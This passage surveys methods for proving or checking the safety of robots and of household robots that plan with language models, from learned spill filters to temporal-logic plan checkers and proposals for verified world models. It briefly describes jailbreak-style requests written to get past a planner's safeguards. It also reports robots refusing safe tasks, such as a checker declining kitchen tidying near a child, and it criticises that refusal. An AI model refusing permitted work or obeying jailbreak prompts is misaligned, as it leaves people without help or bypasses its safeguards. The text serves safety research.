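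In a simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one unsafe run, the filter detected at step 14 that the red blocks were going to fall, and they had fallen by step 28. Over 50 trials, a red block fell in 20 per cent with the filter, compared with 36 per cent without it. In all the other trials with the filter, the robot lifted the green block safely.

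The researchers then gave a real robot arm an open bag of Skittles. To test the filter, they trained a deliberately bad policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. On its own, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials, and often spilled most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four trials, and only a single sweet in three of those. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the world model had never learned how they move.

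These results are promising for a hazard that could not be specified with any earlier method in this field, but they are measurements rather than proofs. Even a perfect calculation of V would establish only that the robot avoids whatever the classifier labels a failure. To conclude that the robot doesn't spill sweets, a verifier must also assume that the classifier recognises every real spill, just as the proof for the school bus assumed that the input showed every active signal. The world model must also predict correctly, and the approximation of V must be good enough. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances, because errors can enter at all three points.

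They measured the combined effect on a task simple enough to solve exactly, steering a car around an obstacle. An exact controller can avoid a collision from all 250 starting positions they chose. The filter, working from images, failed from 10 of them. A version that received the true position but still had to learn V failed from 4, so working from images probably accounts for a good part of the filter's failures.

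In the block simulation, the filter also averages over the possible outcomes that the world model predicts. If an action has a 90 per cent chance of leading to a value of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of leading to −1, the average is 0.8, and the filter allows the action. A dL proof would have to cover the bad outcome. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer could make the filter more cautious by using the worst of several predictions instead of the average.

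Training the filter also required spills, because it can only prevent outcomes that the world model has learned to predict. Of the 1,300 recordings used to train the world model for the bag, 150 show the robot picking it up and spilling sweets. This is not safe learning in the sense used so far. Spilled sweets hardly matter, and engineers could practise with cold water instead of hot drinks, but they can't collect examples of a robot injuring people.

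A household robot could use both methods, with a proven monitor for its distance from people and a learned filter for spills. The monitor should also check the filter's corrections. If the robot can only keep sweets from spilling by swinging its arm towards somebody's face, it should let them spill.

### How to justify a bound on sensor error

In *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer concedes that the situation is worse for sensing than for control. If every sensor could be arbitrarily wrong, no reasoning could connect the car's estimated position to its actual one. He compares this to the demon that Descartes imagined deceiving all his senses. Real sensors usually have only small errors, which a proof can allow for. Platzer therefore considers the true challenge to be justifying a concrete bound on the error "with as little doubt as possible".

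Testing the sensor against the bound requires a very large sample, as does proving safety by mileage. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one image in a million breaks the bound, engineers need about three million independent test images without a violation. A camera taking 30 images a second records a million in a little over nine hours, but consecutive images of the same street are almost identical, so a few days of driving don't provide enough independent ones. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test, which engineers have to think of in advance. A bound established in dry daylight doesn't cover low sun on a wet road.

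A larger error bound is easier to justify but makes the car slower. If the measured distance to the stop sign could be wrong by five metres, the car would need a reading of 14.7 metres instead of 9.7 before it could accelerate. Even with the larger bound, the car would still drive past a sign that its detector had missed.

A second sensor helps more with missed objects. If a camera and a laser scanner each independently miss one sign in a thousand, both miss the same sign only once in a million. But the misses are often not independent, since a branch in front of the sign blocks both sensors. A map that records the sign's position would catch this failure, as long as nobody has moved the sign since the last update.

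## Household robots that plan with language models

A household robot that could locate every object in a kitchen exactly would still have to know what is dangerous there. Decades of work on hand-built knowledge bases such as Cyc did not produce a usable list of such dangers. Large language models offer a shortcut because they learn from recipes, manuals and accident reports, which often mention hazards such as hot pans and wet floors. Vision-language models, which also learn from images, can connect this knowledge to what the robot's camera shows.

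*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that general-purpose models have become very good at running robots, although most robots in use are still industrial machines that do a single job. It cites a projection that manufacturers will ship about 82,000 humanoid robots in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024.

A language model's common-sense knowledge comes without a guarantee because the model writes a plan by predicting likely text, not by deriving it from rules. It may answer correctly that metal doesn't belong in a microwave and still plan to put a metal pot in one. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, 99 per cent of them as intended, still makes 100 mistakes a day.

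### From "heat the soup" to a moving arm

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an instruction to heat some soup. The soup is in a metal pot, and a microwave is nearby.

The robot first turns its camera images into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their properties and their locations. The planner, a language model, receives the instruction, the scene graph and the actions the robot can perform, such as "pick up", "open" and "switch on". It then writes a plan: pick up the pot, open the microwave, put the pot in, close the door, and switch the microwave on.

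Each line of the plan starts a ready-made skill. For "put the pot in", a motion planner calculates a path for the arm, and the motor controllers follow it. Other software at this level stops the arm before it hits somebody.

A household robot can make every movement correctly and still start a fire. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an earlier version of its robot models, therefore separates low-level protection, such as collision avoidance, from "semantic" safety, which concerns the countless common-sense constraints of working around people, many of which rarely come up.

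### A hazard that neither rule names

A designer can write some of these constraints in temporal logic and check each plan against them. Let *on* mean that the microwave is running and *metal* mean that there is metal inside it. Two sensible rules are

$$G(\mathit{on} \Rightarrow \neg\mathit{metal}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad G(\mathit{on} \Rightarrow F\,\neg\mathit{on}).$$

The first rule forbids running the microwave with metal inside, and the second requires the robot to switch it off again. The last step of the plan with the pot breaks the first rule, so a checker rejects the plan.

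Now suppose the soup is in a glass container with a tight plastic lid. The robot puts the container in the microwave, closes the door, switches the microwave on, and switches it off three minutes later. *Metal* is false throughout, so the first rule holds. *On* becomes true and later false, so the second rule holds. The checker accepts the plan, but the container may burst because the steam can't escape.

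The checker applied its two rules correctly, but it has no proposition for the lid, so it cannot distinguish this plan from one with an open bowl. If the designer adds a third rule, G(*on* ⇒ ¬*sealed*), the checker will reject the plan, but the three rules will still allow the robot to hand the hot soup to a toddler.

### Three ways to get the rules

In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), a designer writes safety rules in English and a language model translates them into temporal logic. Someone who knows the logic then checks each formula. The software combines the formulas into an automaton that tracks what each rule still requires. Before each action, the software tests whether the action would break a rule. If so, the robot doesn't carry it out, and a language model explains the violation to the planner, which proposes another action.

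A figure in the paper illustrates the translation with the sentence "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". The model picks out the objects, matches them to names in the robot's vocabulary, and translates the rest of the sentence with letters in their place. Once the names are back in, the formula reads

$$\neg\mathit{grabbed}(\mathit{pie})\;U\;\mathit{in}(\mathit{salmon},\mathit{freezer}).$$

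The formula replaces the fridge with a freezer. It also requires the salmon to end up in the freezer even if the robot never touches the pie, because it uses U instead of the weaker "until". The expert has to look for small slips like these.

*RoboGuard*, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, needs far fewer rules from the designer. The tests used three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid areas that may be hazardous. A trusted language model reads the robot's current map, works through each rule step by step, and writes formulas that fit the situation. For example, if somebody is standing in region 2, it might write G ¬*goto*(region 2). This model never receives the user's messages, so a user can't prompt it to ignore a rule.

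Once the language model has produced a plan, the software checks it formally by translating it into a sequence of propositions and running the sequence through an automaton built from the formulas. If the automaton accepts the sequence, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise the robot falls back on behaviour that satisfies the formulas. The published algorithm accepts or discards a plan as a whole, so it discards a plan even if only one step is bad.

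Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the derived formulas, whatever the planner proposes. They note that safety then depends on whether those formulas match what the designer meant. The guard's failures occurred because the trusted model had left out a formula, for instance because it didn't identify a hammer as a potential weapon.

Wu and colleagues' system, *VIRF*, stores its rules in an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines classes of things and how they relate. One class, "unsafe microwave use", covers any running microwave that contains a metal object. Before the robot moves, the checker applies the effect of each planned action to a copy of the scene graph. After each update, a reasoning program infers what follows and checks whether anything now belongs to a dangerous class.

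In one worked example, which involves heating soup, the scene graph lists a pot but not its material. The ontology states that pots are generally metal, so the reasoner classifies the microwave as unsafe as soon as the plan switches it on. The "logic tutor" then reports to the planner that this step failed because the microwave is on with a metal pot inside. The planner revises the plan so that the soup is poured into a glass bowl and heated in that instead.

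Both plans in the published soup example are abbreviated. The corrected one omits opening the microwave and putting the pot down, which a real robot would need to do.

The fact about pots also shows a limit of this logic, which has no default rules. Adding that a particular pot is ceramic doesn't withdraw the conclusion that it is metal, so the robot would refuse to put it in the microwave. This error is safe, but it makes the robot less useful.

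If a fact is missing and the ontology doesn't supply it, VIRF can treat the fact as unknown and ask the user, which is the same caution the bus needed at the railway crossing.

### What the three teams measured

The table compares the main results. For Safety Chip, it gives the version with expert-checked formulas.

| | Safety Chip | RoboGuard | VIRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | A designer, in English; a model translates and an expert checks | A designer gives three general rules; a model derives the formulas | A model drafts rules from safety documents; experts check them and add their own |
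| What the check establishes | No action breaks a formula | The plan satisfies the derived formulas | No simulated step leads to a listed danger |
| Tasks | 20 simulated household tasks, with up to five rules each | 70 harmful and 10 safe requests, in simulated offices and outdoors | 210 simulated kitchen tasks |
| Unsafe without the check | 62–70% of runs | 92.3% of harmful requests | 11.9% of plans |
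| Unsafe with the check | 0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Tasks completed with the check | 98% | 100% of safe requests | 77.3% |
| Added time | Not reported | One model query, about 4,330 tokens | About 10 seconds |

The rates are not comparable across columns. Yang and colleagues' planner was not given the rules, so its violations are unsurprising. The 92.3 per cent for RoboGuard comes from requests written to get past the planner's own safeguards. Even without RoboGuard, the planner complied with only 1.3 per cent of the same harmful requests when they were put plainly.

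Safety Chip's perfect score mostly confirms that the monitor works as designed. The test counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces, and the simulator supplied the true state of every object. Many of the rules, such as having to switch on the coffee machine before picking up a book, also have little to do with danger. They are a useful test of whether a robot can follow arbitrary instructions, but they don't test common sense.

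The more informative comparison is with a planner that has the rules in its prompt, which followed all of them in only 56 per cent of runs in Yang and colleagues' simulations. They also tried two tasks on a real four-legged Spot robot, with up to ten rules. When there were more than five, the planner with the rules in its prompt broke at least one every time, while Safety Chip broke none.

Newer models do better. When Wu and colleagues gave a Gemini 2.5 planner all the rules as text, only 0.9 per cent of its plans were hazardous. At that rate, a robot doing ten such tasks a day would still produce a hazardous plan about every eleven days, although ordinary chores involve fewer hazards than a safety test.

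VIRF's result of zero hazardous plans also calls for some caution. Even if all 210 tasks had produced a plan, finding no hazardous ones would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4 per cent. Wu and colleagues also corrected the test themselves and changed some of its safety labels. For instance, they relabelled microwaving a whole potato as unsafe because it can explode. The change is sensible, but it means that the same people decided what counted as dangerous in both the rules and the test.

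With a weaker planner, Qwen-72B, VIRF let through hazardous plans in 1.3 per cent of cases. The checker was the same, so those hazards presumably fell outside its rules or its description of the scene. With a still smaller model, VIRF let through no hazardous plans, but it refused 97.9 per cent of the safe tasks and completed none.

The explanations seem to help. When the checker told the planner only that its plan was invalid, the robot completed 63.4 per cent of tasks and refused a third of the safe ones. With explanations, it completed 77.3 per cent and refused 20.2 per cent of the safe ones, a refusal rate that would still frustrate most people.

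The ten seconds in the table are the difference between VIRF's 25.5 seconds and the 15.2 seconds of a planner without a checker. An appendix gives a total of about 3 seconds for checking a complex plan in parallel, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. Neither includes the time to read the scene, because the main experiment used scene graphs that a person had corrected. In a separate test, reading the scene took almost three minutes per kitchen.

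RoboGuard also worked on a real wheeled robot, where it stopped all 35 harmful requests and allowed all ten safe ones. But in one set of tests, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent when its trusted model had to write the formulas without reasoning first.

### Tests of physical common sense

A designer who relies on a model to supply rules needs to know how well the model understands physical danger. Google DeepMind has built a series of benchmarks to test this, called ASIMOV. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced the first in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, using real scenes and hospital injury reports to create about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They also generated "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules to steer a robot, and reported a top alignment rate of 84.3 per cent, measured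 against the answers the benchmark counts as right.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. The paper's examples of common sense include knowing that a box may be too heavy to lift and that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. In one part, models judge how likely and how severe an injury is, including which injury is most likely after a given action. Another part tests whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use. A third uses videos in which a danger develops.

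Models understood danger better in text than in images or video, and they had trouble staying within the physical limits of a specific robot. Small, fast models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem for robots because they often need an answer quickly. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* presents fixing these weaknesses as a step towards meeting industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508, which set out how reliable a safety function has to be.

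The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 models, which pair a reasoning model with an action model that controls the robot's movements. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the benchmark tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands from the action model, reports when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help. By DeepMind's own assessment, the new reasoning model is its safest yet and is better at noticing when someone is close and stopping until the area is clear.

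It is worth testing whether a robot asks for help, because a robot that can recognise when it can't handle a situation doesn't need a rule for every situation. But a benchmark score only measures how often a model did well on selected cases, so it doesn't prove that the robot will do well in a home, where it may meet a case that wasn't tested. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, similarly points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify the whole system or determine what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular site.

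Benchmarks can also leave out whole kinds of danger. Wu and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the hazards in SafeAgentBench, the source of their kitchen tasks, came from simple acts such as throwing, breaking or dropping something. The benchmark's poisoning category includes putting a mobile phone in the fridge. The simulator has no raw meat, children or pets, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a robot washes a knife between cutting raw chicken and preparing salad.

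### Errors between English and logic

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for agents based on language models. They regard specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Mistranslations are often valid code, so a verifier will accept them and prove something about the wrong rule.

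Safety Chip contains an example of how this can happen. Its translation prompt includes sample sentences with their formulas, which the model is supposed to imitate. One sentence states that the robot can't go to B if it hasn't picked up A. The formula next to it is

$$\neg\mathit{grabbed}(A)\;W\;\mathit{at}(B),$$

where W is the weaker "until". If A is a pair of oven gloves and B is the hob, the sentence requires the robot to fetch the gloves before it goes to the hob. The formula forbids it to pick up the gloves until it gets there. The correct version is ¬*at*(B) W *grabbed*(A).

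Yang and colleagues guard against translation errors by having an expert check the formulas. They cite research that found even experts can check a formula more easily than they can write one. The check made a large difference in their simulations. Without it, the robot stayed safe in 84 per cent of runs in one experiment and 94 per cent in the other, and completed fewer tasks because some mistranslated rules hindered it.

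A family can't be expected to check a household robot's formulas the way an expert can check ten formulas for a factory robot. RoboGuard makes checking even harder because it generates new formulas while the robot is working. The designer doesn't have to foresee every situation, but nobody reads the new formulas before the robot acts on them.

VIRF checks rules at the design stage. The model that drafts a rule must cite the sentences it relied on, and an expert compares the rule with them. Out of 124 drafts, the three experts accepted 63 unchanged, edited 29 and rejected 32. They took about three and a half minutes per draft and finished in two days, which is much faster than writing an ontology from scratch. But almost half the drafts were not usable as written, so the experts are still needed.

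### Blocking a step doesn't finish the task

A checker that evaluates one action at a time may intervene too late. Under the rule about metal, Safety Chip would allow the robot to put the pot in the microwave and block only the next step, switching the microwave on. The robot would then have to take the pot out and find another plan.

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, and they cite a study in which it cut household agents' unsafe actions by 65.37 per cent. But they also describe a "verifier tax". In a study of agents that handle transactions, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but the agents kept finding other unsafe routes and in most settings completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly.

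The survey gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow fields, so the exact figures could change a great deal. It also concludes that no existing approach combines sound and complete checking with scalability, a correct link to the real world, and useful behaviour.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan of a software agent, such as one that handles airline bookings, before the agent does anything. It proves that every step has what it needs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible run obeys the company's policy. In one example, the plan cancels a reservation without checking whether the passenger has already flown, so the verifier sends it back to the planner. A monitor still checks each step during execution. If it blocks one, the agent looks up what the verified plan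 allows instead.

On 207 tasks, the agents never broke a written rule, and they completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as they did with the best alternative. This is encouraging because safety and usefulness improved together. The result will be harder to repeat in a kitchen, because a robot can't check whether a pan is hot as reliably as an agent can look up a booking. VIRF also checks the whole plan in advance, which may be one reason its explanations lead to workable repairs.

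### How many hazards do the rules cover?

None of these checks measures specification coverage, the share of real hazards that a written specification rules out. Nobody can calculate this share for a home, because that would require a complete list of hazards, and anyone who had such a list could turn it into rules.

Coverage can be estimated for a fixed set of tests, and VIRF's results show how much the estimate depends on that set. Without any rules, 11.9 per cent of plans were hazardous. With only the 92 rules from safety documents, 11.0 per cent were, so those rules removed less than a tenth of the hazardous plans. With only the 13 hand-written rules, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent.

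More than a quarter of the 92 rules concern food safety and chemicals, such as keeping ammonia away from bleach. The simulator can hardly test these, so its results don't show that the 92 rules are nearly useless. The hand-written rules contain the general knowledge about objects and actions that safety documents take for granted. This agrees with Lenat's description of common sense and suggests that a model can't get all of common sense from documents.

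General rules can improve coverage. Wu and colleagues discuss the danger of a robot putting a cat in a microwave. Safety manuals are unlikely to mention this, but a rule against microwaving any living thing covers it. Similarly, their rule about metal applies to forks, screwdrivers and objects the designer never thought of, as long as the robot recognises that they are metal.

General rules also flag situations they shouldn't. In one of VIRF's test scenes, an adult guides a toddler's hands as they cut vegetables, and somebody asks the robot to tidy the kitchen. The robot refuses and reports a critical hazard because a child is near a sharp object. Wu and colleagues count this as a success. Many parents would disagree, and would expect the robot to put the dishes away in the meantime.

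He et al. check coverage directly by going through the policy document clause by clause and making sure that each rule the monitor can enforce about changing data has at least one formula. This would catch a rule that the designer forgot, but not a hazard that the document leaves out. An airline has a written policy on what its agents may do, but households have never needed to write one.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't protect against risks its rules don't cover, and they recommend keeping a person involved where the stakes are high. Low-level safeguards can make up for some missing rules. Collision avoidance protects a toddler who runs into the kitchen even if no rule covers children, but it won't stop the robot from heating a sealed container.

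## Proofs against a model of the whole environment

The checkers for household robots compare each plan with a list of rules, so they miss any hazard that nobody listed. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious approach, which starts with a mathematical description of the surroundings that covers every effect of the machine relevant to safety. Developers would then prove that the machine is safe relative to that description, or at least put an upper limit on the probability of harm. This position paper argues for a line of research and reports no new system. Sanjit Seshia, who helped draw up the five challenges for verified AI, is one of its 17 authors.

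### Three parts, each with levels

In the proposal, a world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI against both. Because the verifier can check outputs, nobody has to understand the AI's inner workings.

This is the same scheme of E and Φ with two added requirements. The specification should reflect a level of risk that society has accepted, ideally after public deliberation. The world model must include all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can really happen.

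Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if somebody got it to work.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions hide in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | People judge by intuition | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which engineers test against human-made ones | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
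| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Random variations on test templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly | Logic at the top, with neural networks linking some terms to physical states | An automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using the AI's internal states as well |
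| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite run leaves unchecked |
| 9 | | | A bound that the true probability of failure can't exceed, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

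Only verifiers at Levels 8 to 10 give guarantees of the intended strength. The neural network that predicts whether a bag of sweets will spill is a Level 1 world model. A cap on a robot's motor commands needs no world model, because the software can stay within the cap in any environment.

The stop-sign model is harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models at Level 4 or 5, but by their own definitions Level 3 fits this one better, because nobody has derived the car's braking rate from the laws of physics.

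### A dose for a sleeping patient

The requirements model for the hospital drug pump, for example, couldn't represent a visitor pressing the button for a sleeping patient. The figures below are illustrative.

A Level 3 specification is a hand-written formula for a limited property. It might require that, on any day, the probability of the pump giving a bolus to a patient who takes fewer than eight breaths a minute is at most 1 in 10,000.

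For a Level 3 world model, experts would have to agree on causes and probabilities. Suppose they settle on these limits:

- A patient's breathing slows this far on at most one day in 100.
- When it does, somebody presses the button during that time in at most one case in 20.
- When both happen, the breathing sensor misses the problem, and the pump gives the dose, in at most one case in 50.

A Level 9 verifier can multiply these limits, because each one already takes the earlier events as given:

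$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{20}\times\frac{1}{50}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

The pump meets the specification with a factor of ten to spare.

The figure of one in 20 depends on everyday knowledge. A patient this drowsy won't press the button herself, but her husband may hear her groan and press it to help. If the experts forget to include visitors in the model, nobody in it can ask for the dose, so the calculated probability is zero. The verifier's proof is then correct for the model, but its conclusion is false in the ward.

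The experts may also remember the visitors but not know how often they press buttons. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterminism, where the model lists what people might do without giving probabilities, and the verifier has to allow for every possibility. The pump must then be safe even if somebody presses the button every time. This raises the bound to 1 in 5,000, so the pump fails verification. To pass, it would need a sensor that misses at most one case in 100.

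Writing the specification also takes common sense. Eight breaths a minute is a stand-in for dangerous sedation, and some patients are in danger at ten. In the last days of a patient's life, a doctor may accept slow breathing to relieve pain. A Level 4 specification could use a neural network that judges sedation more as a nurse would. The proof would then be about the network's judgment, just as the school-bus proof was about what the input reported.

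### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed and led until 2026. His successor, Ammann, writes in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

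Work began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. The plan covered tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to make AI good at using those tools, and applications. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised £14.2 million for three to six teams of software developers working on the tools. Not all the early projects were about physical machines. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one in which researchers analyse AI that manages business processes.

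In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI development would deliver most of the skills the programme needed. The £18 million set aside for this strand went to the tools.

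ARIA then announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it will not hold its planned second call for cyber-physical applications and will concentrate on cybersecurity instead. Teams from the first phase can finish their work. By late 2026 ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects and given them £22 million. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents.

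ARIA's most prominently featured physical project concerns the supply of medicines. The project team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and is now working with companies on applications. ARIA reports no proof about a running supply chain. As far as public documents show, nobody has yet verified a car, a robot, a power grid or a medical device against a world model of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

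The programme best placed to test the idea on physical systems has put off most of that test, with about a year left to run. The delay doesn't show that the method fails. ARIA says it made the change because AI advanced faster than it had assumed and cybersecurity needs help soonest. Dalrymple adds that information technology gives quicker feedback. Ammann still lists energy, transport, robots and medical devices as later targets.

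### Can anyone model the world closely enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world in which machines operate. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the lander's software, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

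He also doubts that anyone can model the things people most want protection from. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus in a human body for years to predict exactly how it affects people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, makes the same point about DNA and puts the missing knowledge at "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

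This standard is far too strict for most machines. A proof about the pump needs limits on doses and breathing, not the position of every molecule in the patient, and the stop-sign proof needs a braking rate but not the chemistry of the brake pads. A commenter on Dickson's essay complains that he attacks a more ambitious proposal than the real one, which included DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Checking an order against a list of pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe the kind of ambitious system Dickson attacks, an AI that would bound the risk of harm from any given DNA sequence.

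Their main reply is that a world model can allow for its own errors. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system with a safety proof for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and the model is wrong at most once in a million steps. The probability that the car stays safe for an hour is then at least 96.5 per cent. Over a year of driving an hour a day, this bound drops to about two in a million, which is too low to be useful. For the bound to match the human record of one fatal accident per million hours, the error rate ε would have to be about one in 36 billion. The bound is pessimistic, since most model errors don't end in a crash. Still, engineers can't measure an error rate that low, and the formula doesn't give its value.

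Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. I don't think this argument applies to household machines, because a robot that heats soup in a sealed container does damage through lack of knowledge. The inference is doubtful even for a malicious AI, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen.

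They are more convincing when they say that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. A nurse can see that the figure of one in 20 is wrong for a children's ward, where parents sit by the bed all day, but she can't check an assumption buried in training data in the same way. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anybody can write down enough of them.

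### Harm, missing facts and the right machine

The specification might be wrong even if the world model is adequate. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable proxy for harm can fail once a capable system optimises for that proxy. For example, a care robot required to minimise an old man's falls could do so by persuading him never to leave his chair.

Their own sketch of a household robot shows how much remains to be done. The specification requires that no harm come to humans but doesn't define harm. The world model covers the layouts of homes, household tasks and the robot's constraints, but not the people who live there.

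Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This sensibly avoids attributing the patient's illness to the pump. But by this measure, a robot that stands by while a toddler pulls a pan off the hob does no harm, and most parents would want a specification that counts this as harm.

Dickson next objects that even a perfect model needs data about the present situation. He notes that Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, and that Dalrymple and colleagues deal with missing initial data in a footnote. They propose there to infer the missing facts from observations and to be cautious about what remains unknown.

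The same problem arises in settings much simpler than the brain, such as a kitchen. A robot could have a perfect model of how soup heats and spills and still not know that a guest is allergic to peanuts, which no camera would reveal. A robot that relied on caution alone would never serve peanuts to anyone, whereas a person would ask the guest. For the robot to use its world model to decide whether to ask, someone must have included allergies among the things that may be true of a guest.

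A buyer also has to know that the proof applies to the particular machine she is buying. Dickson points out that hidden changes or manufacturing defects could make it differ from the machine the proof describes, so proofs about physical systems will require continuous inspection. Ammann lists much the same problem among the questions her programme still has to answer.

Dickson was probably too pessimistic in expecting major help with proofs only from superintelligent AI, if at all. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof to check the compiled program instruction by instruction. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that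 the project took four weeks and quotes one of the researchers as saying that "there is a long distance to go" before the method covers all software.

But his essay also distinguished proving from modelling, and his view of modelling has held up better. A processor's instruction set defines what each instruction does, so the agents could write a model of the machine and check the code against it. Nobody has a description like that for a kitchen or a hospital ward. Ammann makes the related point that as proofs become easy to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully.

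### What existing proofs assume

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined what such assumptions look like in practice. They went through 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions that support them. They define an assumption as the link between a result about a model and a fact about the world:

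$$(m,x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w,e \models G).$$

Here m is the model, x is the material from the design stage, such as training images, w is the real system, e is its real surroundings, and u is all four together. If the guarantee Ĝ holds for m and the assumption A holds for u, the real-world guarantee G follows. In the school-bus example, Ĝ is the theorem that the car waits until its input no longer shows active signals, A is the premise that the input shows every active signal, and G is the claim that the real car waits for the real bus.

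Li and colleagues gave each assumption one or more subject labels. Of these labels, 53.8 per cent concern the model itself, for instance how it simplifies the system or where it is accurate. Sensing and perception together account for 8.5 per cent. Human behaviour is among the subjects with less than 6 per cent each.

Safety is the most common guarantee, with 27 per cent of the guarantee labels. Yet assumptions about perception make up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees of performance or feasibility. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers take accurate sensing for granted. They mention one exception, whose proof holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, a condition an engineer can test on a real sensor.

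Papers rarely state assumptions about neural networks, and mostly treat a network like any other smooth function. Those that do typically limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. This limit is useful for verifying a network that steers, but is of little use for one that recognises objects, because a network can respond smoothly to every change in an image and still fail to recognise a school bus.

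Many safety results also hold only from certain starting points. The stop-sign theorem, for example, covers only a car that is initially able to stop in time. It doesn't apply if the software restarts when the car is already too close to the sign.

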